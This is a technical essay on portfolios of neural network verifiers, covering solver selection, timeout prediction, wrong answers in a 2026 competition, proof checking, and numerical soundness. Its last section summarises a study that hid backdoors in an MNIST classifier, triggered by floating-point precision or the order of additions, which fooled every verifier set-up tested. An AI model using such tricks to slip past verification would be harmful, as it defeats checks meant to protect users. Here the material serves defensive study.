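| 1 | 47% | 9,256 |
| 10 | 69% | 13,062 |
| 20 | 80% | 17,099 |
| 30 | 85% | 19,970 |
| 32 | 86% | 21,674 |

Every solver had its own core, so the slowdown came from sharing memory and caches. The better of the two selectors, which ran one solver at a time, scored 12,588 (lower is better). The single best solver running alone scored 17,586, so the selector closed 60% of the gap to the virtual best. The selector also beat the fastest of ten solvers running together by a few percent, and the fastest of 32 by a wide margin, while using a fraction of the processor time.

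The figures for 10, 20 and 30 solvers assume that the group always includes the fastest of all 39, which favours parallel running in the comparison. Kashgarani and Kotthoff also left out 19 formulas whose features took more than two hours to compute, which favours selection because a selector would have done poorly on those in practice.

On this evidence, selecting one solver beats running them all in parallel, even on elapsed time, once about ten solvers share a machine. For smaller sets, it may be best to run only some of the solvers. *Automatic Parallel Portfolio Selection* (Kashgarani and Kotthoff, 2023) describes a program that predicts each solver's running time and the uncertainty of that prediction. It runs the solver predicted to be fastest, along with any others whose distribution of likely times overlaps enough with that solver's. Suppose two solvers have predicted times of 100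 and 120 seconds, each with a standard deviation of 20. Their distributions overlap by 62%, so with a threshold of 50% the program would run both. If the second prediction were 200 seconds, the overlap would be about 1%, and the program would run only the first solver. An expanded version of the study reports improvements of up to 32% in PAR10 on problems from SAT solving and related fields.

Users of neural network verifiers seldom have more than two to four strong ones to choose from, so running them in parallel on a machine with many cores is unlikely to cause the severe slowdowns in the table. For an urgent question about one network, running a few CPU verifiers side by side is therefore safer than selecting one, especially if the network looks unlike the networks used to train the selector. For thousands of instances, every core that runs a losing verifier could have been working on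 another instance, so selection becomes more attractive if its predictions are good.

The other difference is hardware. Kashgarani and Kotthoff assume that every solver uses the same resources and does not itself run in parallel. Neither assumption holds for GPU verifiers, so a user with a single GPU often has to choose one verifier for each instance or run several in sequence, as Goose does. A CPU verifier can still run alongside a GPU verifier with little slowdown.

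## Predicting timeouts, and a test where verifiers did not complement each other

A selector picks a verifier before the search begins, but the verifier's progress during the search gives further evidence of whether it will finish. *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025) used that evidence to stop runs that were unlikely to produce an answer within the time limit. This cut running time by 64% on average and lost few answers. The same predictions could reduce the computation a parallel portfolio needs, but König concluded that the verifiers in this study did not complement each other enough for that.

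### What the predictor measures

The features available before branch and bound starts include the margin at the unperturbed input, the bounds from the verifier's first incomplete pass, the smallest margin that a failed attack reached, and the number of unstable ReLUs. For VeriNet, they also include the share of rival classes that its first linear program rules out.

The other features change during the search. They include the number of cases created so far, the number bounded, the share proved safe, the depth of the search tree and the current bounds on the margin. For verifiers that process cases in batches on a GPU, the predictor also uses the number of batches completed and the time the last one took.

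Kaulen and colleagues found that features describing the search tree mattered most for all three verifiers. The initial bounds helped mainly early in a run. The number of unstable ReLUs had little influence, probably because the runs ended long before the tree could reach its full depth. The importance of the search-tree features may help explain why Kareem had so little success with selection, using features from before the search or its very beginning.

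### Training and stopping

The method checks a run every ten seconds, with a separate classifier for each checkpoint. To train the classifiers, Kaulen and colleagues ran the verifier on training instances with the full time limit. They recorded the features at every checkpoint and whether the verifier eventually solved the instance. Instances solved before a checkpoint stay in its training data with their final feature values, so the classifier also learns what a finished run looks like.

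Each classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees (200 here) that each learn from a different random sample of the data. The share of trees that predict a timeout serves as the probability of one. The method stops the run at time t if

P_t(timeout | features at time t) > θ

where θ is a confidence threshold that the user chooses. With θ = 0.99, at least 199 of the 200 trees have to predict a timeout. A stopped run returns "unknown", so a bad prediction can lose an answer but can't produce a wrong one.

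The threshold has to be high because a long run passes many checkpoints and a single wrong prediction of a timeout ends it. A run that needs 300 seconds passes 29 checkpoints. If each carried an independent 0.5% risk of wrongly stopping the run, the total risk would be about 14%. Real predictions for the same run are correlated, so the risk would normally be lower.

### The test and its results

Kaulen and colleagues tested the method on α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval, a GPU verifier that grew out of the same research as BaDNB. Each run had 600 seconds, one H100 GPU and 28 processor cores. All three used settings their developers had prepared for the annual competition.

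The 11 benchmarks contain 7,519 instances. Five benchmarks use the correctly classified images among the first 1,000 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The other six have 500 instances each, generated with the competition's scripts. Where a competition benchmark offered several networks or radii, Kaulen and colleagues chose the combination that had caused the most timeouts.

They trained and tested separately for each verifier and benchmark, training on four fifths of the instances and testing on the rest, and rotating until every instance had been in a test set. They simulated the stopping on recorded runs instead of interrupting live ones.

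The table gives the number of instances solved without and with early stopping at θ = 0.99, followed by the share of the original running time used. "Marabou" here is a benchmark from the developers of the Marabou verifier.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | VeriNet | Oval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×100 (MNIST) | 960 | 868 → 868, 70% | 580 → 576, 28% | 430 → 430, 9% |
| 8×100 (MNIST) | 947 | 767 → 766, 43% | 501 → 500, 22% | 387 → 386, 4% |
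| Conv Big (MNIST) | 929 | 918 → 918, 68% | 868 → 868, 49% | 842 → 841, 41% |
| Conv Small (MNIST) | 980 | 979 → 969, 80% | 931 → 931, 94% | 958 → 958, 100% |
| ResNet 2B (CIFAR-10) | 703 | 619 → 619, 28% | 576 → 576, 46% | unsupported |
| Marabou (CIFAR-10) | 500 | 193 → 192, 5% | 176 → 168, 12% | 187 → 185, 9% |
| Oval21 (CIFAR-10) | 500 | 210 → 207, 15% | 158 → 155, 26% | 201 → 199, 19% |
| ViT (CIFAR-10) | 500 | 251 → 251, 5% | unsupported | unsupported |
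| SRI ResNet A (CIFAR-10) | 500 | 198 → 197, 7% | 133 → 133, 14% | unsupported |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 361 → 360, 20% | 279 → 279, 49% | unsupported |
| TinyImageNet | 500 | 421 → 421, 31% | 356 → 354, 66% | unsupported |

The 64% saving is an average that gives equal weight to each of the 27 combinations of verifier and benchmark. The saving in total GPU time is larger, at 77% (from 1,072 to 242 hours), because the method works best where timeouts are common. The method lost 41 of 13,348 answers.

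The savings are so large because runs that ended without an answer had used roughly 93% of the GPU time. On the Marabou benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 193 instances in a total of about half an hour and spent 51 hours on the rest. But on 5×100, successful runs took about half of the total running time, so even a perfect predictor could have saved only the other half.

On average, the classifiers identified 84% of timeouts and wrongly stopped 5% of the solvable runs still going after ten seconds. They did worst where they had few training examples. On the Marabou benchmark, each verifier solved only 11 to 15 instances after the first ten seconds, and the classifier for VeriNet stopped about half of VeriNet's.

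Ten of α,β-CROWN's 17 lost answers come from Conv Small and seem to result from a flaw in the set-up. α,β-CROWN left only one of the 980 instances unsolved, so when that instance was in the test set, the training data contained no timeouts. The published averages, 82% accuracy with 20% of solvable runs wrongly stopped, are what would result if the classifier stopped all eleven runs in that test set and none in the other four test sets. Waiting until the training data contain some timeouts before stopping any run would prevent this.

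The reported savings also leave out the full-length runs needed to produce training data. If someone wants to verify 1,000 images on one network and uses full-length runs on 800 of them for training, early stopping applies only to the other 200, and a 64% saving on those is about 13% overall. With 10,000 images and the same 800 for training, the overall saving would be about 59%. Training the classifiers takes a fraction of a second, so a user could start with fewer runs and retrain as results come in, though Kaulen and colleagues did not test this.

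The savings are measured against running every instance for ten minutes, and a shorter fixed limit might have achieved some of them without a classifier. On Conv Big, α,β-CROWN solved only one instance after the first ten seconds. A ten-second limit would have lost that answer but saved nearly all the time spent on unsolved instances, whereas the classifier at θ = 0.99 saved only a third of the total time.

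### Choosing the threshold

Kaulen and colleagues repeated the test with lower thresholds. These are the totals over all 27 combinations:

| Threshold θ | GPU hours | Share of original time | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 1,072 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.99 | 242 | 23% | 41 (0.3%) |
| 0.9 | 125 | 12% | 120 (0.9%) |
| 0.5 | 67 | 6% | 506 (3.8%) |

Compared with no early stopping, a threshold of 0.99 saves about 20 GPU hours for each lost answer. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 saves about an hour and a half for each additional lost answer, and lowering it again to 0.5 saves only nine minutes for each. A threshold of 0.5 may still suit someone who wants a quick estimate of a network's robustness, but the estimate would be biased towards easy instances because the lost answers all come from runs longer than ten seconds.

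### Why exact running times are harder to predict

Kaulen and colleagues also trained random forests to predict the running time itself from the features at ten seconds. They measured the result partly with R², which is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. For α,β-CROWN, it was 0.88 on 5×100 and 0.87 on 8×100, but −0.13 on the Marabou benchmark and −8.10 on Conv Big. Kaulen and colleagues concluded that the predictions did not generalise well enough to be useful, and König wrote in the thesis that precise extrapolation to new instances "seems impossible".

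The difficulty arises partly because few runs end between ten seconds and ten minutes, which leaves few different times to learn from. On Conv Big, nearly every run still going at ten seconds timed out, so these runs had the same recorded time. The second sum in the formula is then tiny, and even moderate errors push R² far below zero.

The time limit also removes information, as it did for Goose's predictor, because every longer run counts as 600 seconds. Predicting whether a run will time out doesn't require knowing how much longer it would take. To predict times beyond the limit, König suggests first running verifiers with much longer time limits to see whether and when they solve hard instances.

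The running-time model also had the harder test, because it made one prediction at ten seconds, while the timeout classifiers could wait for more evidence whenever their confidence was low. This may explain some of the difference in success.

### Stopping members of a portfolio

A parallel portfolio wastes time on its slower members and, as König points out, on instances that no member can solve. A timeout predictor could reduce both kinds of waste, and the time saved could go to the members still running.

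Suppose verifiers A, B and C run on one core each and share a budget of 1,800 processor-seconds. On one instance, A needs 900 seconds and the other two would never finish. An even split gives each verifier 600 seconds, so A runs out of time. If a predictor instead stops B after 60 seconds and C after 120, A can use the remaining 1,620 seconds, which is enough for it to finish.

| Verifier | Time needed | Time used, even split | Time used, with stopping |
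|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 s | 600 s, no answer | 900 s, solved |
| B | never finishes | 600 s | 60 s |
| C | never finishes | 600 s | 120 s |
| Total | | 1,800 s, unsolved | 1,080 s, solved |

The answer arrives after 900 seconds, past the original 600-second limit, so this helps someone with a fixed amount of computing more than someone with a deadline.

The study's classifiers could not do this as trained. They predict whether a run will finish within 600 seconds, and A would not, so a correct prediction would stop A as well. A portfolio that moves time from one verifier to another needs classifiers trained on runs long enough to cover the extra time, so collecting the training data takes more computation.

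Wrongly stopping a verifier would also do the most damage on the instances for which a portfolio is useful. If only verifier A can solve an instance, stopping A leaves it unsolved, whereas if B can solve it too, stopping A only delays the answer. A sensible portfolio might therefore keep its last remaining verifier running, or require a more confident timeout prediction before stopping a verifier that often solves instances the others miss.

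Researchers in software verification have tried a similar idea with analyses that run one after another. *Timeout Prediction for Software Analyses* (2023) describes a classifier used to decide whether an analysis should get its whole time slot or stop early, so that one that won't finish doesn't take time from the others. Running neural network verifiers one after another in this way would suit a user with one GPU.

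### Little complementarity among tuned verifiers

In the thesis that includes this study as a chapter, König raises the possibility of using the predictor in a portfolio, but reports that the three verifiers "did not display sufficient performance complementarity" on these benchmarks. König suggests that this could be because each verifier ran with benchmark-specific settings.

The published totals fit that conclusion but can't confirm it. α,β-CROWN solved the most instances on all 11 benchmarks, so choosing the best verifier for each benchmark would add nothing. On Conv Big and Conv Small, it left only 12 instances for the others to solve. But Oval solved only six fewer instances than α,β-CROWN on the Marabou benchmark and nine fewer on Oval21. Without results for individual instances, we can't tell whether the two verifiers solved nearly the same instances or quite different ones.

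Tuning is a plausible explanation, because good settings can remove a weakness that another verifier would otherwise cover. But this test also differed in other ways from the 79-network study, where König and colleagues found complementarity under default settings. All three verifiers here use branch and bound, and Oval implements the bounding methods of α,β-CROWN. The test included no star-set method and no SMT solver like Marabou, which had contributed a lot on MNIST at larger radii. The time limit was ten minutes instead of an hour.

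The choice of instances matters too. Some of the competition's scripts leave out images that a quick attack or a simple bound can settle, which removes cases where one verifier wins because it has a better attack. Each verifier in the competition also ran only on benchmarks it supported, whereas in the 79-network study, errors accounted for most of the possible gain from a GPU portfolio over the best single verifier.

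The result weakens the general case for portfolios but doesn't refute it. Someone who can tune one strong verifier may need few others, but the results under default settings are a better guide for someone who can't. Tuning is still hard. According to Ladner and colleagues, that difficulty was one reason for entering SuperSimple, a simple baseline, in the 2026 competition, to indicate what non-experts can achieve.

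The result also doesn't apply to every kind of tuned portfolio. Developers tune a verifier to do well on a whole benchmark, which tends to make good verifiers succeed on the same instances. Hydra, which built König's MIP portfolios, instead selects settings that make up for the other members' weaknesses, so the success of those portfolios doesn't conflict with the lack of complementarity in this test.

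### Separating tuning from the choice of benchmarks

A direct test would run the same verifiers on the networks from the 79-network study and on the 11 benchmarks used here, first with default settings and then with tuned ones, keeping the verifier versions, hardware and time limit fixed. It would then compare how much a portfolio could improve on the single best verifier in each case.

If tuning the default settings cut the room from 6% to 2% on the 79 networks and from 5% to 2% on the 11 benchmarks, tuning would be the main cause. If the room were 6% on the 79 networks and 2% on the 11 benchmarks whatever the settings, the benchmarks would be the cause. Tuning might also reduce the room on only one set, in which case its effect would depend on the networks.

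The experimenters would have to repair loading errors before both runs, so that the repairs don't count as an effect of tuning. They would also need new settings for most of the 79 networks, since the competition never covered those networks. The fairest way to get these settings is to give every verifier the same automatic tuning method and the same tuning time, on instances kept out of the test. Including at least one SMT or star-set verifier would show whether the three verifiers failed to complement each other partly because their methods are similar.

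The part of this experiment that needs the least compute would be informative on its own. It consists of rerunning α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval on the 11 benchmarks with default settings, and comparing the instances each one solves with those it solved in the existing tuned runs. The tuned runs took 1,072 GPU hours, or about 11 days on the four-GPU machine that Kaulen and colleagues used. The default runs would probably take somewhat longer because more of them would time out.

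## When a verifier in the portfolio gives a wrong answer

A parallel portfolio stops at the first answer, so if that answer is wrong, a slower verifier that would have been right never finishes. Counts of solved instances can hide such errors, because a wrong unsat answer that no other tool contradicts is counted as solved.

### How errors add up

A false sat answer is easy to catch because the verifier has to supply a counterexample, which the user can run through the network to see whether the class changes. A false unsat answer normally comes with no evidence, so the user has to solve the instance again to check it. It is also the more dangerous error, because the user trusts a network that has a counterexample.

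Let p_i be the chance that verifier i answers unsat on an instance that has a counterexample. A portfolio of k verifiers can return a false unsat only if at least one member does, so

P(false unsat from the portfolio) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k

A portfolio's chance of a false proof on a non-robust instance is at most the sum of its members' chances, whether or not their errors are related. If three verifiers have chances of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5%, the portfolio's chance is at most 0.8%. On 1,000 non-robust instances, it would give up to eight false proofs on average, compared with one from the most reliable verifier alone. The real number may be lower, because another member can find a valid counterexample before the faulty one answers. Per-instance selection runs only one verifier, so the chances don't add up. If it picked each of the three equally often, and its choices were unrelated to their errors,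 its chance would be their average, about 0.27%.

### Wrong answers in the competition

In the regular track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded 1,135 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Five of the 13 tools gave none: Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v (a Python successor to NNV).

| Tool | Penalised answers | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, mostly safeNLP (661) |
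| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), three others (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Dist Shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These totals mix harmless errors with dangerous ones. Agate's developer, David Shriver, says that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. The organisers penalised 661 of Agate's answers on safeNLP, but other tools found valid counterexamples for 662 instances, so most of Agate's sat answers there were probably right even though its counterexamples were invalid. A portfolio that checked counterexamples would have rejected Agate's and lost only some time.

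ACT's record is more worrying. On Dist Shift, it was right on all 64 robust instances but found a valid counterexample for only one of the other eight. The organisers penalised its answers on the remaining seven. The published totals do not show whether those answers were false unsats or sats with invalid counterexamples. If they were false unsats, we would have strong reason to doubt ACT's 200 unsat answers on the ViT benchmark, the largest apparent gain available to a portfolio that year.

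SobolBox shows how an unsound tool can seem to improve a portfolio. It samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and answers unsat if this range contains no violation. The true range may be wider, so its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". On cGAN, α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 instances, and SobolBox received credit for an unsat answer on the remaining one. But the organisers penalised SobolBox on two of the 12 instances that had counterexamples, so its extra answer is weak evidence of robustness.

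The number of recorded errors is also a minimum, because an unsat answer counts as wrong only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample. In 2026, the counterexample had to violate the property with no tolerance when the organisers ran it in a fixed software environment. If its output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that supplied it still received full points, but the counterexample could not be used to mark another tool's unsat answer wrong. Two contradictory answers could therefore both earn points, as happened on CIFAR-100 in the 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe.

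### Tests with known answers

Researchers can measure false unsat answers more directly by hiding counterexamples in a network. *SoundnessBench* (2024) does this by training networks to misclassify chosen inputs while remaining robust on most others. The counterexamples must be hard for ordinary attacks to find, because a verifier whose opening attack found one would never run the code that produces proofs. The original benchmark has 206 hidden counterexamples across 26 networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers.

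The 2026 competition used a version with 60 instances. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39, PyRAT seven and CORA none. Most tools that missed counterexamples left those instances unsolved instead of answering unsat. The exceptions were NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, the only tools with penalised answers on this benchmark. PyRAT, CORA and Vibecheck each gave 14 unsat answers, and no counterexample contradicted any of them.

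The 225 constructed instances in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* test for the opposite error. They are all robust, so every sat answer is false. Marabou returned five, NeuralSAT two, nnenum one, and α,β-CROWN and PyRAT none. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. Several verifiers returned sat when the radius was 0.999 times the exact radius at which the network's answer can first change. If the exact radius is 0.05, for example, the gap is 0.00005. The exact radii come from a MIP solver that has its own tolerances, so the labels become less certain when the gap is even smaller.

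A set of robust instances can't reveal a false unsat, since a program that always answered unsat would get a perfect score. So Troxell and colleagues also generated instances with a radius slightly above the exact one, and these exposed a serious bug in an open-source verifier. They withheld the verifier's name to keep their paper anonymous during review.

The bug affected properties made of several alternatives joined by "or". Robustness is usually such a property, because a counterexample may belong to any of the wrong classes. The verifier's MIP step checked the alternatives one by one but returned only the last result. Suppose a slightly altered image of a 3 can pass for a 5 but not for a 9. If the verifier checks 9 last, it finds no counterexample there and returns unsat, even though it has already found that one exists for 5.

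The error appeared only when the MIP step was switched on and an earlier alternative had a solution but the last one had none. Troxell and colleagues proposed a fix, which the developers accepted. The verifier now returns "sat" as soon as it finds a solution for any alternative, and "unsat" only after ruling out all of them. If it finds no solution but can't rule out every alternative, it returns "unknown".

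### Checking counterexamples and requiring agreement

A portfolio should always check a counterexample, since this takes one run of the network. It must do so before stopping its other members, so that they can continue if the counterexample fails. It should also recompute the output from the input instead of relying on the output the verifier reports. The competition organisers do this because some tools' reported outputs were missing or did not match the network's.

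For unsat answers, a portfolio can wait until two verifiers agree. If the verifiers' errors are independent and have the chances given above, the chance that at least two of the three give a false unsat is below 0.002%, compared with up to 0.8% when one answer is enough. But if a bug in shared code makes all three fail on the same 0.1% of non-robust instances, requiring agreement can't reduce the chance of a false unsat below 0.1% on non-robust instances where no verifier finds a counterexample first.

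Requiring two verifiers to agree on unsat makes the portfolio lose every unsat answer that only one verifier can give. In the earlier example with nine instances, A and B both solved 1 to 7 and C solved 6 to 9. If all nine are robust, requiring agreement leaves instances 1 to 7, no more than A solves alone. The rule removes exactly the instances that count towards a verifier's marginal contribution. The portfolio also takes longer, because it has to wait for the second unsat answer.

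With three or more verifiers, a portfolio that requires two to agree can keep some of its gain over the best single verifier. On MNIST in the 79-network study, the three GPU verifiers together solved 2,308 instances at a radius of 0.012, and 2,282 of those were solved by at least two of them. Requiring agreement would have lost at most 26 instances, and the portfolio would still have solved at least 35 more than β-CROWN alone. This assumes that each verifier gets its full hour, so it could take up to three times as much computing as running β-CROWN alone.

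If a portfolio of two verifiers reports unsat only when both agree, it can't report unsat more often than the weaker one does. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN had 1,982 correct unsat answers and Vibecheck had 1,947. The totals for each benchmark imply that they agreed on between 1,751 and 1,947 of these instances, so requiring agreement would have removed between 2% and 12% of α,β-CROWN's unsat answers. PyRAT is less likely to share α,β-CROWN's errors because it uses zonotopes, but requiring those two to agree would have removed at least 20%.

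Different verifiers can make the same error because they rely on the same software. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple all compute bounds with auto-LiRPA, and several tools can call Gurobi. Verifiers can also share errors through the parser that reads the property. Under the competition's old file format, each developer wrote a separate parser, and the parsers differed in small ways. The new format comes with ready-made parsers, which should prevent such differences, but a bug in one of them could affect every tool that uses it.

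Other checks take less computation. A portfolio can keep running an attack for a while after an unsat answer, since one valid counterexample disproves it. ACT compares neuron values on sampled inputs with its computed bounds. Any value outside its bounds reveals a bug, but this check does not catch everything, since ACT still had ten answers penalised.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also support an unsat answer with a proof that a simpler program checks, so that the user needs to trust only the checker. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that verifiers are usually too complex to prove correct and that it is more realistic to prove a small checker correct.

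*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes such a system for Marabou. The proof is a tree that follows the verifier's case splits. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers that make the linear constraints add up to a contradiction. For the network worked by hand earlier, the proof would split at x = 0. Assuming a margin of zero or less would then lead to the contradictions 0.6 ≤ 0 on one side and 0.1 ≤ 0 on the other. The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every input and that each sum is correct, regardless of how the verifier chose the split or found the multipliers.

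If a proof check fails, the unsat answer may still be right, because rounding errors can invalidate the proof even when the conclusion is true. The verifier can then pass the failed branch to a proof-producing SMT solver and insert that solver's proof into the proof tree.

The checker can contain bugs too. Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a separate checker written in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving properties of them.

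The main drawback of proofs is their size, whereas a counterexample is just one input. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that proof size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Producing short proofs for every unsat instance would imply that the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most researchers doubt.

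*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that shrink proofs by removing facts the verifier learned during its search but did not need for the final proof. The best method shrinks proofs by 37% to 82% and cuts checking time by 30% to 88%. It adds 7% to 20% to the running time of a verifier that already produces proofs, so the total overhead compared with a verifier that produces none is higher.

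If every verifier in a portfolio produced proofs, users would need to trust only the proof checker. The portfolio could then accept an unsat answer from a single verifier, which a rule requiring agreement would reject. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a solver-independent format for such proofs, with exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. The competition organisers hope to require proofs of unsat answers eventually, but they did not do so in 2026. Until the strongest tools provide proofs, a user could run a fast verifier on every instance and use Marabou to produce proofs for the few answers that matter most, provided that it can solve those instances.

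### An error that every verifier shares

A correct proof about a network's mathematical formula may not hold for the program that runs it. Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the precision and the order of the additions. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, computed from left to right, gives 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴ in 32-bit.

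*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) used this effect to hide backdoors in an MNIST classifier. A neuron computes a sum like the one above, and its result decides whether the network behaves normally or gives wrong answers. One network was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit. Another had the same two accuracies on a single GPU, depending on whether it processed ten images at a time or one, because the batch size changed the order of the additions.

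They then tested eight verifiers in ten set-ups on the first 100 test images. The table shows how many set-ups missed the backdoor, that is, declared at least one image robust. The last row shows an older attack, which exploits rounding errors inside the verifier instead.

| What triggers the wrong behaviour | Set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|
| Numerical precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest version | 0 of 10 |
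| Order of additions, harder version | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest version | 10 of 10 |
| Rounding errors inside the verifier | 3 of 8 |

Checking whether verifiers agree can help against the older attack, which fooled only verifiers that use an optimiser. If MIPVerify wrongly answers unsat, a bound-propagation tool such as β-CROWN would not agree. The harder version of the order attack fooled β-CROWN but not DeepZ, a zonotope verifier, and β-CROWN and MIPVerify would have agreed on the wrong answer. No combination of these verifiers would have helped against the two attacks that fooled all ten set-ups.

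A checked proof would not help either, because it is about the same mathematical formula. Computing the bounds in exact arithmetic would fix the problem only if the deployed network also used it.

These networks are deliberately malicious, and none of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried triggered the hardest version. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the outputs only slightly, so it should matter mainly when the proved margin is close to zero. The risk is greater for anyone verifying a network from an untrusted source.

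Szász and colleagues offer a partial solution. They show that bound propagation can cover the deployed network if it uses the same precision, rounding and order of additions as the network does. That order must never change in deployment, which may lose some of the speed of parallel hardware. The verification must also be repeated whenever a change of hardware, software library or batch size alters the arithmetic.
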